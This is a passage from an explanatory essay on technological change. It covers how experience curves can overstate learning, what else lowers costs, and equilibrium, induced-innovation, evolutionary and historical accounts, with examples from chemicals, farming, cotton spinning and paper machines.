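If there is no learning, the elasticity is 1, and h and z are both 3% a year, the measured exponent is 0.03/0.06, or 0.5. The analyst would report a learning rate of 29% when the true rate is zero. Nordhaus (2011), in an earlier summary with the same title, uses less extreme numbers. With an elasticity of 1, other progress of 1% a year and other demand growth of 4%, a true exponent of zero is measured as 0.2. A true exponent of 0.25, which is a learning rate of 16%, is measured as 0.4, which is a rate of 24%.

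Dividing the first equation by g shows that the measured exponent is r + h/g, so the error is h/g. The error is positive whenever some progress is unrelated to production, and a given amount of such progress causes a larger error in a slow-growing industry.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and z is 4% in each of three industries. In all three, cost falls by 1.9% a year, output grows by 5.9% a year and the experience curve has a progress ratio of 80%. They differ only in why costs fall:

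| True learning exponent (r) | Progress unrelated to production (h) | Fall in cost if a government buys enough to double cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.322 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.161 | 0.95% a year | 10.6% |
| 0 | 1.9% a year | none |

The three industries would have identical records of sales and costs, but a policy of early purchases would work well in the first and fail in the third. In the second, it would cost far more than an estimate from the curve, since halving the learning rate can make such a policy several times more expensive.

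Nordhaus also fitted the curve to data on US businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2007. He got a learning exponent of 0.278 when learning was the only explanation he allowed, but 2.15 when he added a time trend. An exponent of 2.15 means that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 77%, which is absurd because everything other than learning would have to make these businesses roughly 7% less productive every year. In a second test, on 34 industry groups, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The correlation between the estimates with and without a time trend was only 0.009.

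These tests are good evidence that the method is unreliable for broad industries, but weaker evidence about factory records, because an industry group combines many products and firms. Sahal's ratio probably also explains some of the very high exponents. In an old industry with slow growth, g is small, so p/g is large whatever the cause of the progress.

Nordhaus was mainly worried about climate policy. Energy modelers often use experience curves to choose between technologies, and they credit each unit with lowering the cost of later ones, as Spence's firm does. If the learning exponent is too high, the model underestimates the technology's full cost and selects too much of it.

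### What else lowers costs

The clearest evidence that research is the hidden cause of the curve comes from a large chemical company. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) fitted learning curves to 221 of the company's specialty chemicals, then used its cost and research records and the knowledge of its staff to find out why some costs fell faster than others. The products with the strongest relation between cost and experience were those the company had deliberately worked on, mainly by researching how to make them. Production experience had generally not prompted or guided this research.

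Cumulative output still mattered, because it was related to how much the company expected to sell. Suppose a research project costs $200,000 and would save 10 cents per kilogram. It pays for itself only if the company sells more than 2 million kilograms, so managers will choose it for a chemical that already sells well. Costs then fall most for the products with the largest cumulative output, even if nobody has learned anything by making them.

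This evidence comes from only one company, but its records are much more detailed than those used in most studies of learning curves. The finding does not rule out a policy of early purchases, because if expected sales lead firms to do research, a government can lower a product's cost by promising to buy it for years to come. A single large order that everyone knows will be the last would give the firm experience but little reason to do research.

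Some technologies improve before anyone sells them. Funk and Magee (2015), cited by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, found large improvements in technologies with hardly any accumulated production experience. Learning by doing in a factory cannot explain these improvements, and Wright's formula gives no cost when cumulative production is zero. A defender of the formula could count prototypes as production, but researchers make them, so this comes close to calling research a kind of production. The evidence covers only the early life of a technology, and production experience may still matter later.

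In a related study, Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. This supports the general form of Moore's law over Wright's. However, they measured experience by the number of patents per year, which is a poor measure of what factories have learned.

Economies of scale can produce the same line. Suppose doubling the size of a factory raises its total costs by only 60%, so cost per unit falls by 20%. If an industry doubles the size of its factories each time its cumulative output doubles, it will have an 80% experience curve without any learning. Scale seems to matter in renewable energy. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker reported that larger production volumes, factories, devices and installations had all helped to cut costs. He also said that solar panels in Japan became much cheaper only after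 substantial funding went into applied research.

Input prices are another possible cause. If silicon makes up half the cost of a solar panel and its price halves, the panel's cost falls by a quarter, even if panel makers have changed nothing. Costs can also rise, and the same speaker's examples included US and French nuclear reactors and Lockheed's Tristar airliner. The builders may still have learned from experience in such cases, but other influences outweighed whatever they learned.

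The choice of technologies may also bias the record. As Clancy points out, technologies that fail to get cheaper never become mature products, and people forget them. Those that remain have had both falling costs and rising output, so a collection of experience curves probably makes steady progress look more common than it was.

### Adding research to the curve

If research is the missing cause, it seems natural to include it. A two-factor learning curve does this by adding K, a measure of accumulated research, usually past spending:

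C = C(1) × n^(−b) × K^(−c)

The exponent b measures the effect of production and c the effect of research. This is better than leaving research out, but K tends to grow steadily too, so Sahal's problem still applies. Suppose cumulative production grows by 10% a year, accumulated research grows by 5%, and cost falls by 3%. These trends fit equally well if b is 0.3 and c is zero, if b is zero and c is 0.6, or if both are 0.2, so only departures from the trends can show which values are right.

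In their work on energy technologies, Söderholm and Sundqvist added a time trend to equations that included research. The trend tended to pick up the effect of research, while the estimated effect of experience stayed fairly stable. This is somewhat reassuring about the estimate of b, but the estimate of c depends heavily on whether the analyst includes the trend.

A second difficulty is that production and research affect each other. If a firm does research because it expects high sales, as the chemical company did, higher sales lower costs partly through research. The two-factor curve attributes that part to research, so b understates how much a lasting increase in demand would lower costs. An industry's own research budget also leaves out ideas borrowed from other industries.

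Research can even appear to raise costs. Dosi and colleagues (2017) found that research-intensive sectors in India tended to have negative learning rates. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer take this as a sign that the research went into better products, which cost more to make, and that the cost data did not adjust for quality.

### What would separate the causes

An exponent that is too high does not mean that true learning is zero. In Nordhaus's second example, learning accounts for 0.25 of the measured 0.4. The error can also be fairly small when an industry grows quickly. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year and other progress is 3%, h/g is only 0.1, and a measured learning rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 14%. (Fast-growing industries may have unusually high h, though, since rapid progress is one reason for their growth.)

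Sahal's result does not favour time over learning. Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law coincide when production grows steadily, so a good fit to the latter is weak evidence against learning. Time is also just a stand-in for research, basic science, borrowed ideas and anything else the analyst has not measured.

Psychology experiments provide independent evidence that practice helps. People get faster at tasks such as reading upside-down text as they practise, and their improvement follows a power law. The researcher decides how much each person practises, so the direction of cause is clear. These results make it hard to believe that practice has no effect in factories, but they do not show how much of an industry's progress comes from it.

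To measure that, an analyst needs something that changes production without directly changing costs. Söderholm and Sundqvist tried this with instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses only the part of the change in experience that comes from such an outside influence. The method works only if the influence affects costs through experience alone, which is often hard to establish.

Another approach is to model the market in more detail. In *Winds of Change*, Covert and Sweeney (2022) studied wind turbines without any data on manufacturers' costs. They estimated how much wind farm developers value features such as rotor size, and used a model of competition between a few large manufacturers to infer each turbine's cost. They then related those costs to manufacturing experience. Unlike a simple plot of prices, this method accounts for changes in profit margins and in the product.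 However, the inferred costs are only as reliable as the model of competition.

Clancy describes an ideal experiment: pick technologies at random, increase their production enormously, and compare their costs with those of technologies left alone. Random selection would ensure that falling costs had not caused the higher output. Later, the experimenter would cut production almost to zero. Costs should then keep falling at the same pace if time drives the decline, almost stop falling if experience does, and rise if scale does. Nobody has run this experiment, but American military production in the Second World War came fairly close, because battlefield needs largely determined demand and output rose quickly before it fell.

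## The equilibrium view of technological change

Even a perfect experiment on production and cost would not explain why firms produced as much as they did, or why they spent what they did on research. Most economists study such questions with an equilibrium model, in which people and firms pursue their aims as well as they can, markets clear, and the outcome follows from preferences, resources and technology. In the 1950s these models took technology as given. Much of the theory since then has tried to explain technology within the model.

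### Technology as a set of blueprints

A production function gives the largest output that a firm or a country can get from each combination of inputs. It helps to picture a library of blueprints. Suppose a factory knows three ways to make 100 chairs a week, and a machine costs 500 a week:

| Blueprint | Workers | Machines | Cost if a worker costs 500 | Cost if a worker costs 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
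| A | 10 | 2 | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5,000 | 9,200 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6,000 | 8,800 |

When the wage rises from 500 to 1,200, the factory switches from B to C and cuts its labour per chair by a third. It already had both blueprints, so it has learned nothing new. Economists call this factor substitution, a movement along the production function. Technical change would mean a new blueprint, such as one with 4 workers and 4 machines, which would be cheapest at either wage.

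The border between substitution and technical change depends on which designs the library contains. According to Hayami and Ruttan's *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development* (1971), the economist W. E. G. Salter included every design that existing science makes conceivable, even if nobody has drawn it. On his definition, an engineer who spends a year working out a new assembly line from known principles is only substituting. The part of the fall in Wright's labour hours that came from extra tooling would not count as technical change either.

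Robert Solow applied the production function to a whole economy in 1956 and 1957. A common version is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is capital's share of income, and A is the level of technology. Taking growth rates, the growth of A equals the growth of output minus a times the growth of capital minus (1 − a) times the growth of labour. If a is 0.25, output and capital both grow by 3% a year and labour grows by 1%, then A grows by 3 − 0.75 − 0.75, or 1.5%. This remainder is the Solow residual.

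The residual was large. Romer (1990) notes in *Endogenous Technological Change* that an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value as a century earlier, and that economists in the 1950s attributed almost all of this increase to technology. Later studies gave more weight to labour and capital. Solow knew that technical change might respond to economic conditions, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* points out, but his model took its rate as given.

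The good fit of such functions to national data is weaker evidence for them than it appears. Output equals wages plus profits by definition, and this alone implies that the residual equals the growth of the wage plus the growth of the profit rate, each weighted by its share of income. If those shares are fairly stable, the formula will fit well whether or not the economy has a production function of that kind. Sahal's result about experience curves is a reason for similar caution.

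### When one input becomes dear

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that if labour becomes more expensive relative to other inputs, inventors will look for ways to save labour. Salter and others objected that a firm wants to lower its total cost, whichever input it saves. A competitive firm also hires each input until the last dollar spent on it brings in exactly a dollar, so at the margin no input is more expensive than any other.

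Syed Ahmad answered this objection in 1966 by comparing whole research projects. Suppose a ton of grain takes 10 units of labour and 10 of land. One project would cut the labour to 6 units, and another that costs the same would cut the land to 6. If labour costs 3 per unit and land costs 1, the labour-saving project lowers the cost of a ton from 40 to 28, while the land-saving project lowers it only to 36. With the prices reversed, the land-saving project saves more. Salter was right about the last dollar spent on each input, but a successful project reduces total spending on an input, so the same percentage cut saves more on the input that accounts for more of the cost.

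Ahmad's argument requires firms to know roughly what each project would achieve. Hayami and Ruttan, two agricultural economists, thought it was enough for managers to have a vague idea of a few alternatives, with advice from their engineers. The larger problem for them was that much farm research takes place in public experiment stations, which do not maximise profit. They proposed that farmers who face an expensive input press the stations for ways to use less of it, and that the scientists respond because solving an important problem brings them money or prestige.

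They tested this theory of induced innovation on the United States, where land was plentiful and labour scarce, and Japan, where the reverse was true:

| | US, 1880 | US, 1960 | Japan, 1880 | Japan, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land per male worker (hectares) | 10 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Power per male worker (horsepower) | 1.8 | 40.9 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Fertiliser per hectare (kg) | 1.5 | 41.6 | 13 | 260 |
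| Output per male worker (1880 = 100) | 100 | 680 | 100 | 453 |
| Output per hectare (1880 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 100 | 280 |

American farmers got machines that let each worker cultivate more land, while Japanese farmers got rice varieties that turned cheap fertiliser into higher yields. In the US data, relative prices accounted for more than 80% of the variation in land and power per worker. The results for Japan were much poorer, perhaps because land and power per worker changed so little there. The match was best for fertiliser use, which rose in nearly the same way in both countries as fertiliser became cheaper relative to land.

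The contrast between the countries is persuasive, but the regressions are less so. They used one observation every five years, and series that trend steadily for 80 years will tend to correlate whatever the cause. Hans Binswanger, then a graduate student, also noticed that the test could not separate induced innovation from factor substitution. He developed a method that divides the change in each input's share of cost into a part due to substitution and a part due to shifts in the production function, and only the second part bears on Hicks's idea. Hayami and Ruttan (1993), in *Induced Technical and Institutional Change Evaluation and Reassessment*, later called their own method more of a plausibility test, though they judged that the theory had since passed stricter tests in many market economies.

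Prices alone were not enough. In the 1960s, fertiliser was cheaper relative to rice in Southeast Asia than it had been in Japan at the start of the century, yet yields stayed low. Hayami and Ruttan argued that the region lacked varieties that responded to fertiliser and the research institutions to breed them quickly. This seems right, but it means the same price signal can have very different effects depending on what a country has already built.

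Ruttan saw a smaller example at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1964, when a Japanese plant physiologist and an American agronomist got different results from the same fertiliser experiment. The Japanese scientist had used a lot of labour on weeding. The American had waited until the weeds were competing with the rice and then sprayed, killing some of the rice as well. Ruttan concluded that scientists who work abroad keep using methods suited to what is scarce in their home countries. But both men faced the same prices in the Philippines, so their habits are at least as good an example of the influence of history.

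The supply of scientific ideas matters too. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) review a dispute over whether demand or science drives invention in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*. A Pentagon study traced 20 weapons systems back over 20 years and found that military need had motivated most of the important research. Studies for the National Science Foundation looked much further back and found a larger role for science, so the answer depended partly on how long a period each study covered. F. M. Scherer's analysis, the only one they found that tested both explanations together, supported both. Inventions in capital goods closely followed investment, but inventions in industrial materials were less closely tied to demand, and adding a measure of each industry's scientific opportunities improved the explanation.

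### Research for profit

Induced innovation explains which input a firm would like to save, but not how a private firm recovers the cost of its research. Arrow's model avoids this problem by making knowledge a free by-product of investment. Romer objected that this leaves the link between investment and knowledge unexplained and rules out deliberate research. He wanted a model in which technology drives growth, people develop it largely for profit, and a design can be reused at no extra cost once it exists.

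He called a design nonrival because one factory's use of it does not limit another's. It is also partly excludable, since patents or secrecy can keep some users out. A worker's skill, by contrast, is rival because the worker cannot be in two places at once.

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's paper gives 2 trillion megabytes, apparently a slip for bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and the firm does not need to design the drive again. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes, so doubling every input, including design time, would triple output.

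Under perfect competition, the price of a drive falls to the cost of making one more, so sales pay for the factory and the workers but not for the 10,000 hours of design work. No profit-seeking firm would then design the drive. Romer therefore gave each firm a monopoly over its own design and let new firms enter until the expected profit just covered the cost of research. Firms set their own prices in this equilibrium, so the equilibrium approach does not depend on perfect competition.

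Researchers in the model also build on all earlier designs, so a constant research staff can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. But inventors earn nothing from the help their designs give to later inventors, which is partly why the market devotes too few skilled people to research. A larger market raises the growth rate by making research more profitable, much as expected sales guided research at the chemical company. The model thus gives a reason for costs to fall faster in a growing industry even if nobody learns from production.

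### Which technologies get the research

Romer's model determines how much research firms do. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) also lets firms choose which input their research will help. Two forces affect this choice. The price effect encourages research that helps scarce inputs, because the goods made with them are expensive. The market-size effect encourages research that helps abundant inputs, because more people will use the result. For example, a machine for surgeons can sell at a high price, but a machine for shop assistants has more potential users.

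Whether the price effect or the market-size effect dominates depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes, so scarcity raises prices a lot and the price effect dominates. If σ is above 1, the market-size effect dominates, and if σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

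Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles relative to unskilled workers. In a version of the model where research uses ordinary goods, the technology that helps skilled workers changes relative to the other by a factor of 2^(σ−1). The relative wage of skilled workers first changes by 2^(−1/σ), then settles at 2^(σ−2) once research has responded:

| σ | Relative level of skilled workers' technology | Relative wage at first | Relative wage after research responds |
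|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 | 2 |

All figures start at 1. In the last row, skilled workers become more numerous, and their relative wage ends up higher because so much research now serves them. In the first row, research shifts towards unskilled workers, but this still helps skilled workers' relative wage. The two groups are poor substitutes, so when unskilled workers produce more, firms need more skilled work to go with it.

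Hicks's idea is therefore a special case. Research concentrates on the scarce input when the inputs are hard to substitute for each other, as land and labour may have been on Japanese and American farms. When they are easy to substitute, it concentrates on the abundant input. This makes the theory more precise, but anyone applying it needs an estimate of σ that does not come from the trend in technology they want to explain.

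### Learning that runs out

These models leave little room for learning during production. In Romer's model, a new design never improves after it is introduced. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, combined research with learning by assuming that only a limited amount can be learned from making each product.

He had historical reasons for the limit. People have always produced things, so if learning by doing had no limit, technology should have improved fairly steadily throughout history. Instead, for millennia Europeans used a harness that half-strangled their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. China is a more direct problem for Arrow's model, in which a growing workforce keeps productivity rising. China's population grew enormously in the 600 years after the Song dynasty, but its technology hardly advanced.

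Young also thought it wrong to treat inventions as finished products. James Watt improved the steam engine in 1765, but at first it was used mainly to pump water out of mines. In 1869, water still supplied 48% of the primary power in US manufacturing. A new technology often starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it only after years of use and improvement.

In Young's model, firms patent a sequence of increasingly advanced goods. Workers who make a recent good learn things that lower costs across the economy, while workers who make a fully mature good learn nothing new. Which activity limits growth depends on the size of the market:

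- In a small market, invention does not pay. A patent would earn profits in proportion to the workforce L, and at an interest rate r it is worth L/r in units of labour. If inventing a good takes more labour than that, nobody invents, learning runs out and growth stops. Faster learning would not help.
- In a very large market, firms patent goods so far ahead of the economy's experience that they cannot yet make them profitably. Half of the production workers make goods that still have something to teach. Long-run growth is then ψL/(2 + ψc), where ψ is the speed at which each worker learns and c is the labour needed to invent a good. A research subsidy does not raise this rate, because firms already have more inventions than they can use.
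- Between these extremes, policies that promote either research or learning can change the growth rate.

Young's example of an invention ahead of its time is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of about 1832, a mechanical computer that needed more precise parts than British craftsmen could make. The model is a reasonable compromise between the two explanations of falling costs. Production lowers costs for a while, but a product's learning curve eventually flattens, and an industry's experience curve can stay straight only if new products keep replacing old ones. The model does not show how quickly learning runs out in any real industry, and a government would need to know this before choosing between subsidies for production and for research.

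### What equilibrium models leave out

The main advantage of these models is that they make explicit who gains from an innovation and how each person or firm would respond if conditions changed. An economist can change one condition, such as a research subsidy, and calculate the new outcome. Economists can also compare what the market does with what would be best for everyone. Arrow and, later, Petrakis and colleagues used this comparison to judge whether firms invest enough, which they could not have determined from a plot of cost against output.

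Critics reply that the models leave out the process they are meant to explain. Romer's model treats researchers as an input and designs as an output, without describing how research produces designs. Nelson (2005) argues in *Where Are We Now on an Evolutionary Theory of Economic Growth* that economists added growth to a theory of equilibrium, and that no theory that assumes continuing equilibrium can explain innovation. In the alternative he developed with Sidney Winter, firms have limited knowledge, search for better methods and spread the ones that work.

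What happens during the search can matter a great deal for learning curves. Where engineers understand a technology well, they can test ideas on paper, in models or in pilot plants before committing to production. Where they understand it poorly, they may have to build the thing and see what happens. Nelson expects progress to be slower in the second case. His argument also implies that production experience should matter more there, but a single research parameter hides the difference. (He admits that his own early models with Winter went too far the other way and gave knowledge too small a role.)

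Equilibrium theorists usually defend the black box on the grounds that abstraction makes claims testable. A simple model gives a definite prediction, whereas a detailed account of how each invention came about can fit almost any outcome. Romer's model, for example, predicts that more researchers will bring faster growth, but the number of researchers in the United States has risen several times over since 1950 without a lasting increase in the growth rate. The prediction failed clearly enough that later theorists changed the assumption behind it.

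The defence works less well when theorists can redefine their terms. In the 1970s, the South Korean government pushed farmers to adopt a rice variety called Tongil, even in places that did not suit it. Larry Burmeister argued that the state had directed this innovation and prices had not induced it. Hayami and Ruttan answered that it was an "ultra" form of induced innovation, in which officials did what an undeveloped market could not. If innovation counts as induced both when farmers ask for it and when an authoritarian government imposes it, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Hayami and Ruttan conceded that what leads individuals to respond to changed conditions "remains largely a black box".

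### More than one equilibrium

Equilibrium models give history some role. In Young's model, past learning determines what the economy can make today, although the order in which people learned does not matter. History can matter more when a model has several equilibria. This can happen because an equilibrium only requires that nobody gains by changing course alone, and more than one outcome may meet that condition.

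Suppose 100 firms each choose a petrol van or an electric van. A van of either type costs 100 to run if no other firm has that type. Each other firm with the same type makes fuel or charging stations more common, which lowers the cost by 0.3 for petrol and 0.5 for electric. If all the firms use petrol vans, each pays 70.3. If they all use electric vans, each pays 50.5. In either case, a firm that switched alone would pay 100, so no firm wants to switch. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although every firm would be better off if all used electric vans.

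In the model, ending up with petrol costs each firm about 20, but preferences and technology do not determine whether firms end up with petrol or electric vans. Firms might coordinate on electric vans if they all expected the others to choose them. Otherwise the result may depend on which type the first few firms happened to buy.

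## The historical view of technological change

Economists can use an equilibrium model to list the outcomes that the van market might settle on, but in such a model the first few firms' purchases are an accident. Economists who take the historical view make such early events part of the explanation. They argue that what a firm or country can do well today depends on the techniques it has already used, and that most of its next improvements will start from those techniques.

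In 1997 the *Economic Journal* published an exchange on the sources of technical change, which Dixon (1997) introduced in *Controversy*. Ruttan opened the exchange with *Induced innovation, evolutionary theory and path dependence* (Ruttan, 1997), a condensed version of his 60-page working paper, *Sources of Technical Change* (Ruttan, 1996). He had helped to develop the theory of induced innovation, but in the working paper he argued that it and its two main rivals were nearing a dead end.

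Ruttan complained that induced innovation theory does not explain how firms learn and search, a point he and Hayami had already partly conceded. Evolutionary theory attempts to describe those processes, and he considered it more realistic. Path dependence theory emphasizes how the order of small, early events affects later outcomes. But Ruttan thought it applied only to network technologies, which become more useful as more people adopt them, and only until those gains ran out. He wanted economists to treat the three approaches as parts of a more general theory.

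Giovanni Dosi and Gavin Wright replied. Dosi objects more broadly to equilibrium economics, and he said so bluntly at a 2016 roundtable, published by Teece (2019) as *Roundtable discussion Nathan Rosenberg Memorial Issue*. He asked whether an account of innovation should begin with how knowledge develops or with the incentives people face. He also doubted that maximising describes firms' behaviour well, or that economists learn much by assuming that whatever they observe must be an equilibrium. Wright, an economic historian at Stanford, titled his reply "Towards a More Historical Approach to Technological Change".

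If path dependence applies only to networks, history may matter for telephone systems but not much for cotton mills, mines or paper machines. The main argument for giving history a wider role predates this debate and does not depend on networks.

### Learning that stays with one technique

In 1969 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz objected to the usual depiction of technical progress as a shift of the whole production function. A factory that learns to run its machines better may have learned nothing of use to a factory that makes the same product by hand. Under localised technical change, each technique has its own learning curve, and learning improves the technique in use while leaving the others largely unchanged. Paul David applied the idea to economic history in *Technical Choice, Innovation and Economic Growth* (1975). Firms choose a technique to suit current prices and then improve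 it through use, so those prices can shape what is possible long after they have changed.

Suppose two countries can each make a product using either of two techniques. The labour-heavy technique takes 10 hours of work and 20 in machine costs per unit, and the machine-heavy technique takes 4 hours and 50 in machine costs. Using a technique for a year cuts its labour hours and machine costs by 3% but doesn't change those of the other technique.

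| Cost per unit | Wage of 4 an hour | Wage of 6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-heavy, new | 60 | 80 |
| Machine-heavy, new | 66 | 74 |
| Labour-heavy, after ten years of use | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Machine-heavy, after ten years of use | 48.7 | 54.6 |

The first country always has a wage of 4 and uses the labour-heavy technique. The second has a wage of 6 for ten years, so it uses the machine-heavy technique. Its wage then falls to 4, but it keeps using that technique. Its machine-heavy plants cost 48.7 per unit, while a labour-heavy plant would cost 60 because nobody in the country has learned to run one. The two countries now pay the same wage but use different techniques, and current prices do not explain the difference.

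The second country will keep using the machine-heavy technique only if the high wage lasts long enough. If the wage fell after three years, the technique would cost 60.2 at the lower wage, and the country would go back to using labour. If it fell after four years, the technique would cost 58.4, and the country would keep using it.

The result also depends on how much of the learning is specific to one technique. If everything the second country learned had improved both techniques equally, it would have returned to the labour-heavy one at 44.2. With these numbers, it keeps the machines only if less than about 72% of the improvement carries over to the labour-heavy technique. It would also switch if it could copy what the first country had learned, so localised learning makes differences in countries' histories matter only when knowledge does not spread easily between them.

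An owner who foresaw the fall in wages might have chosen the labour-heavy technique, which would have cost more for ten years and less afterwards. Ignoring interest, its total cost would have fallen below that of the other technique in the 25th year. Few managers could have known that the wage would fall, and few would have waited 25 years for the benefit.

Ruttan's point about gains running out still partly applies here. If learning on the machine-heavy technique stops, as it does for any one product in Young's model, the other technique could in principle catch up, but someone would first have to use it at a loss.

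### Gavin Wright on how a nation learns

*Can a Nation Learn?* (Gavin Wright, 1999) studies how the United States overtook Britain in output per person around 1890. Whether knowledge crosses borders is close to its central question. Wright argues that technological progress was the work of strongly national networks, meaning people who share a technical language and work on similar problems, though they may never have met. Much of what the members know is in their terminology, procedures and equipment, so an outsider cannot pick it up just by reading a patent.

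By the usual measure, the Solow residual, learning accounts for only about 10% of US growth in the nineteenth century, and more land, labour and capital account for the rest. Gavin Wright objects that people had to learn in order to expand those inputs, and his best example is minerals. Within about thirty years the United States became the world's leading producer, or nearly so, of 17 minerals, from coal and copper to tungsten and salt. In 1913 its share of world production was well above its share of the reserves now known to have existed then. Chile led in copper until the 1880s and had nearly regained first place by the 1930s, so geology alone does not explain the American lead in between.

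He attributes the lead to decades of investment in knowledge. By 1860, 29 of the 33 state governments had paid for geological surveys. Columbia University opened a school of mines in 1864, and by 1893 more than twenty American schools offered mining degrees. He considers it strong evidence that the learning was national that a school in New York City trained engineers for remote western mines. This is a persuasive correction to the residual, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of demand, since a large industrial economy would have mined its deposits early even with ordinary geologists.

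Cotton spinning is closer to the two-country example. British mills used the mule, which needed skilled men and had to stop drawing out and twisting the yarn in order to wind it. American mills moved to the ring, a continuous machine that girls and young women could tend, though it strained the cotton more. Each choice suited its country at first. Britain had skilled spinners, and its mills could buy many kinds of cotton in Liverpool, the world's largest cotton market. American mills made long runs of standard cloth with unskilled workers.

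According to Gavin Wright, the reasons for the split between British mule spinning and American ring spinning then grew stronger. British mills trained new mule spinners by placing them with experienced ones. American mills replaced their unskilled workers with successive waves of immigrants and relied on specialised machine makers for improvement. Ring spindles ran at 5,500 revolutions per minute in the 1850s and 10,000 by 1880. By 1907–08, mules made up 84% of British spindles but only 18% of American ones. In Germany, Russia and France, the share was between 50% and 60%.

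Localised learning would produce figures in that order, with the two pioneers at the extremes and the later adopters in the middle. Prices could also have produced it if skilled spinners stayed cheap in Britain, but they stayed cheap partly because the mills kept training them. Japan shows that the split was not permanent. At Teece's roundtable, Gavin Wright described how Japanese mills in the 1890s adapted the ring to a country with plentiful labour by importing longer-fibred American cotton and adding workers to mix it with other cotton before spinning. He claims that the way Americans improved technology persisted, not that the United States was locked in to particular techniques.

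Firms could benefit from sharing what they learned, although earlier arguments about learning treated leakage as a reason firms would invest too little. Gavin Wright draws on Robert Allen's study of English and American ironmakers, who openly published the heights and temperatures of their furnaces. Some managers wanted a professional reputation, some firms owned mines that would gain value if everyone's furnaces improved, and some expected useful information in return. Machine makers shared what they knew because publicity brought customers.

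He also uses Romer's argument that an idea is worth more in a larger market, so he is not rejecting growth theory. But he adds that market size matters only where people face similar problems. The American South was part of the same large country as the North and still fell behind. U.S. Steel, whose expertise had developed around northern conditions, bought the South's largest steel producer. It had trouble with local ores, labour and product quality, and after an enthusiastic start it largely neglected the business.

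### Bottlenecks

None of this explains which problem an engineer will work on next. Ahmad had compared the savings from different research projects, but Rosenberg looked at the machines in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). He argued that firms always want lower costs, so this cannot explain when or where an improvement occurs. Complex production processes have weak points that are obvious to the people who run them, and these attract much of the inventive effort.

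One of his examples is the bicycle craze of the 1890s. A new forming tool could shape the outside of a wheel hub faster than ordinary drills could bore the inside. Suppose each operation had taken ten minutes on its own machine, and the forming tool cut the shaping to two. The factory would still finish only six hubs an hour, because drilling each one would still take ten minutes. Faster drilling would then raise output. The makers adopted a drill with an oil channel that cooled the cutting edge and washed out the chips, which brought the two operations closer in speed.

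High-speed steel had wider effects. At the Paris exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed tools that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, when the previous limit for heavy cuts was about 22. Existing machine tools could not take the strain, so their makers had to redesign the frames, gears and controls. A price change might have started such a sequence, but nobody would have learned from it that the gears needed redesigning. Rosenberg cautioned that historical examples by themselves prove nothing. His examples also include only problems that somebody solved.

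### Routines, search and selection

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned a similar picture of the firm into a formal model in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, investing and making decisions, rather than choosing the best option from a known list. A firm keeps its routines as long as profits are satisfactory. When profits disappoint, it searches for alternatives, usually close to what it already does or by copying a competitor, and adopts what it finds if that would be more profitable at current prices. Selection occurs because firms with better routines earn more and grow faster.

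Selection can lower an industry's average cost even if no firm improves. Suppose two firms start at the same size and sell the same product for 100, but one makes it for 90 and the other for 80. If the first grows by 10% a year and the second by 20%, the industry's average cost falls from 85 to about 83 in ten years. Cumulative production also rises, so the industry's experience curve would slope downwards even though neither firm has learned anything.

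Prices still affect which methods firms adopt in the model. When wages rise, more of the labour-saving methods that firms find pass the profit test, so the economy shifts towards saving labour, as Hicks expected, even though no firm compares research projects. Nelson and Winter also found that the totals from a simulated economy of such firms fitted an ordinary production function well, although no firm chose its methods from such a function. This is another reason not to take a good fit as proof of the equilibrium account.

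Ruttan's verdict on this work looks too harsh in one respect, because *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) reviews a large body of later research. But at Teece's roundtable, Dosi complained that standard economics had absorbed only "homeopathic quantities" of that research.

### Paper machines from 1915 to 1940

*Technological Change as Historical Process* (Cohen, 1984) follows the American pulp and paper industry through a boom and a slump. The industry's main machine, the fourdrinier, forms wet pulp into a sheet on a moving wire screen, then presses and dries it. These machines were huge, specialised and hard to sell or move. Six that dated from 1860 were still running in 1937. Mill owners therefore had good reason to prefer improvements they could fit to their existing machines, a tendency Cohen calls evolutionary bias.

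Electric drives with a separate motor for each section were one such improvement. In 1921 Westinghouse advertised gains of 25% to 50% in speed and production on many existing machines, though it may have exaggerated. Over two decades, higher speeds caused problems elsewhere, following the sequence of bottlenecks Rosenberg described. Water had less time to drain from the pulp, so mills installed longer wires. After each increase in speed, the sheet formed badly until someone made a compensating change. Mills also replaced the dryer bearings, once greased with lumps of suet, with sealed ones that used circulating oil.

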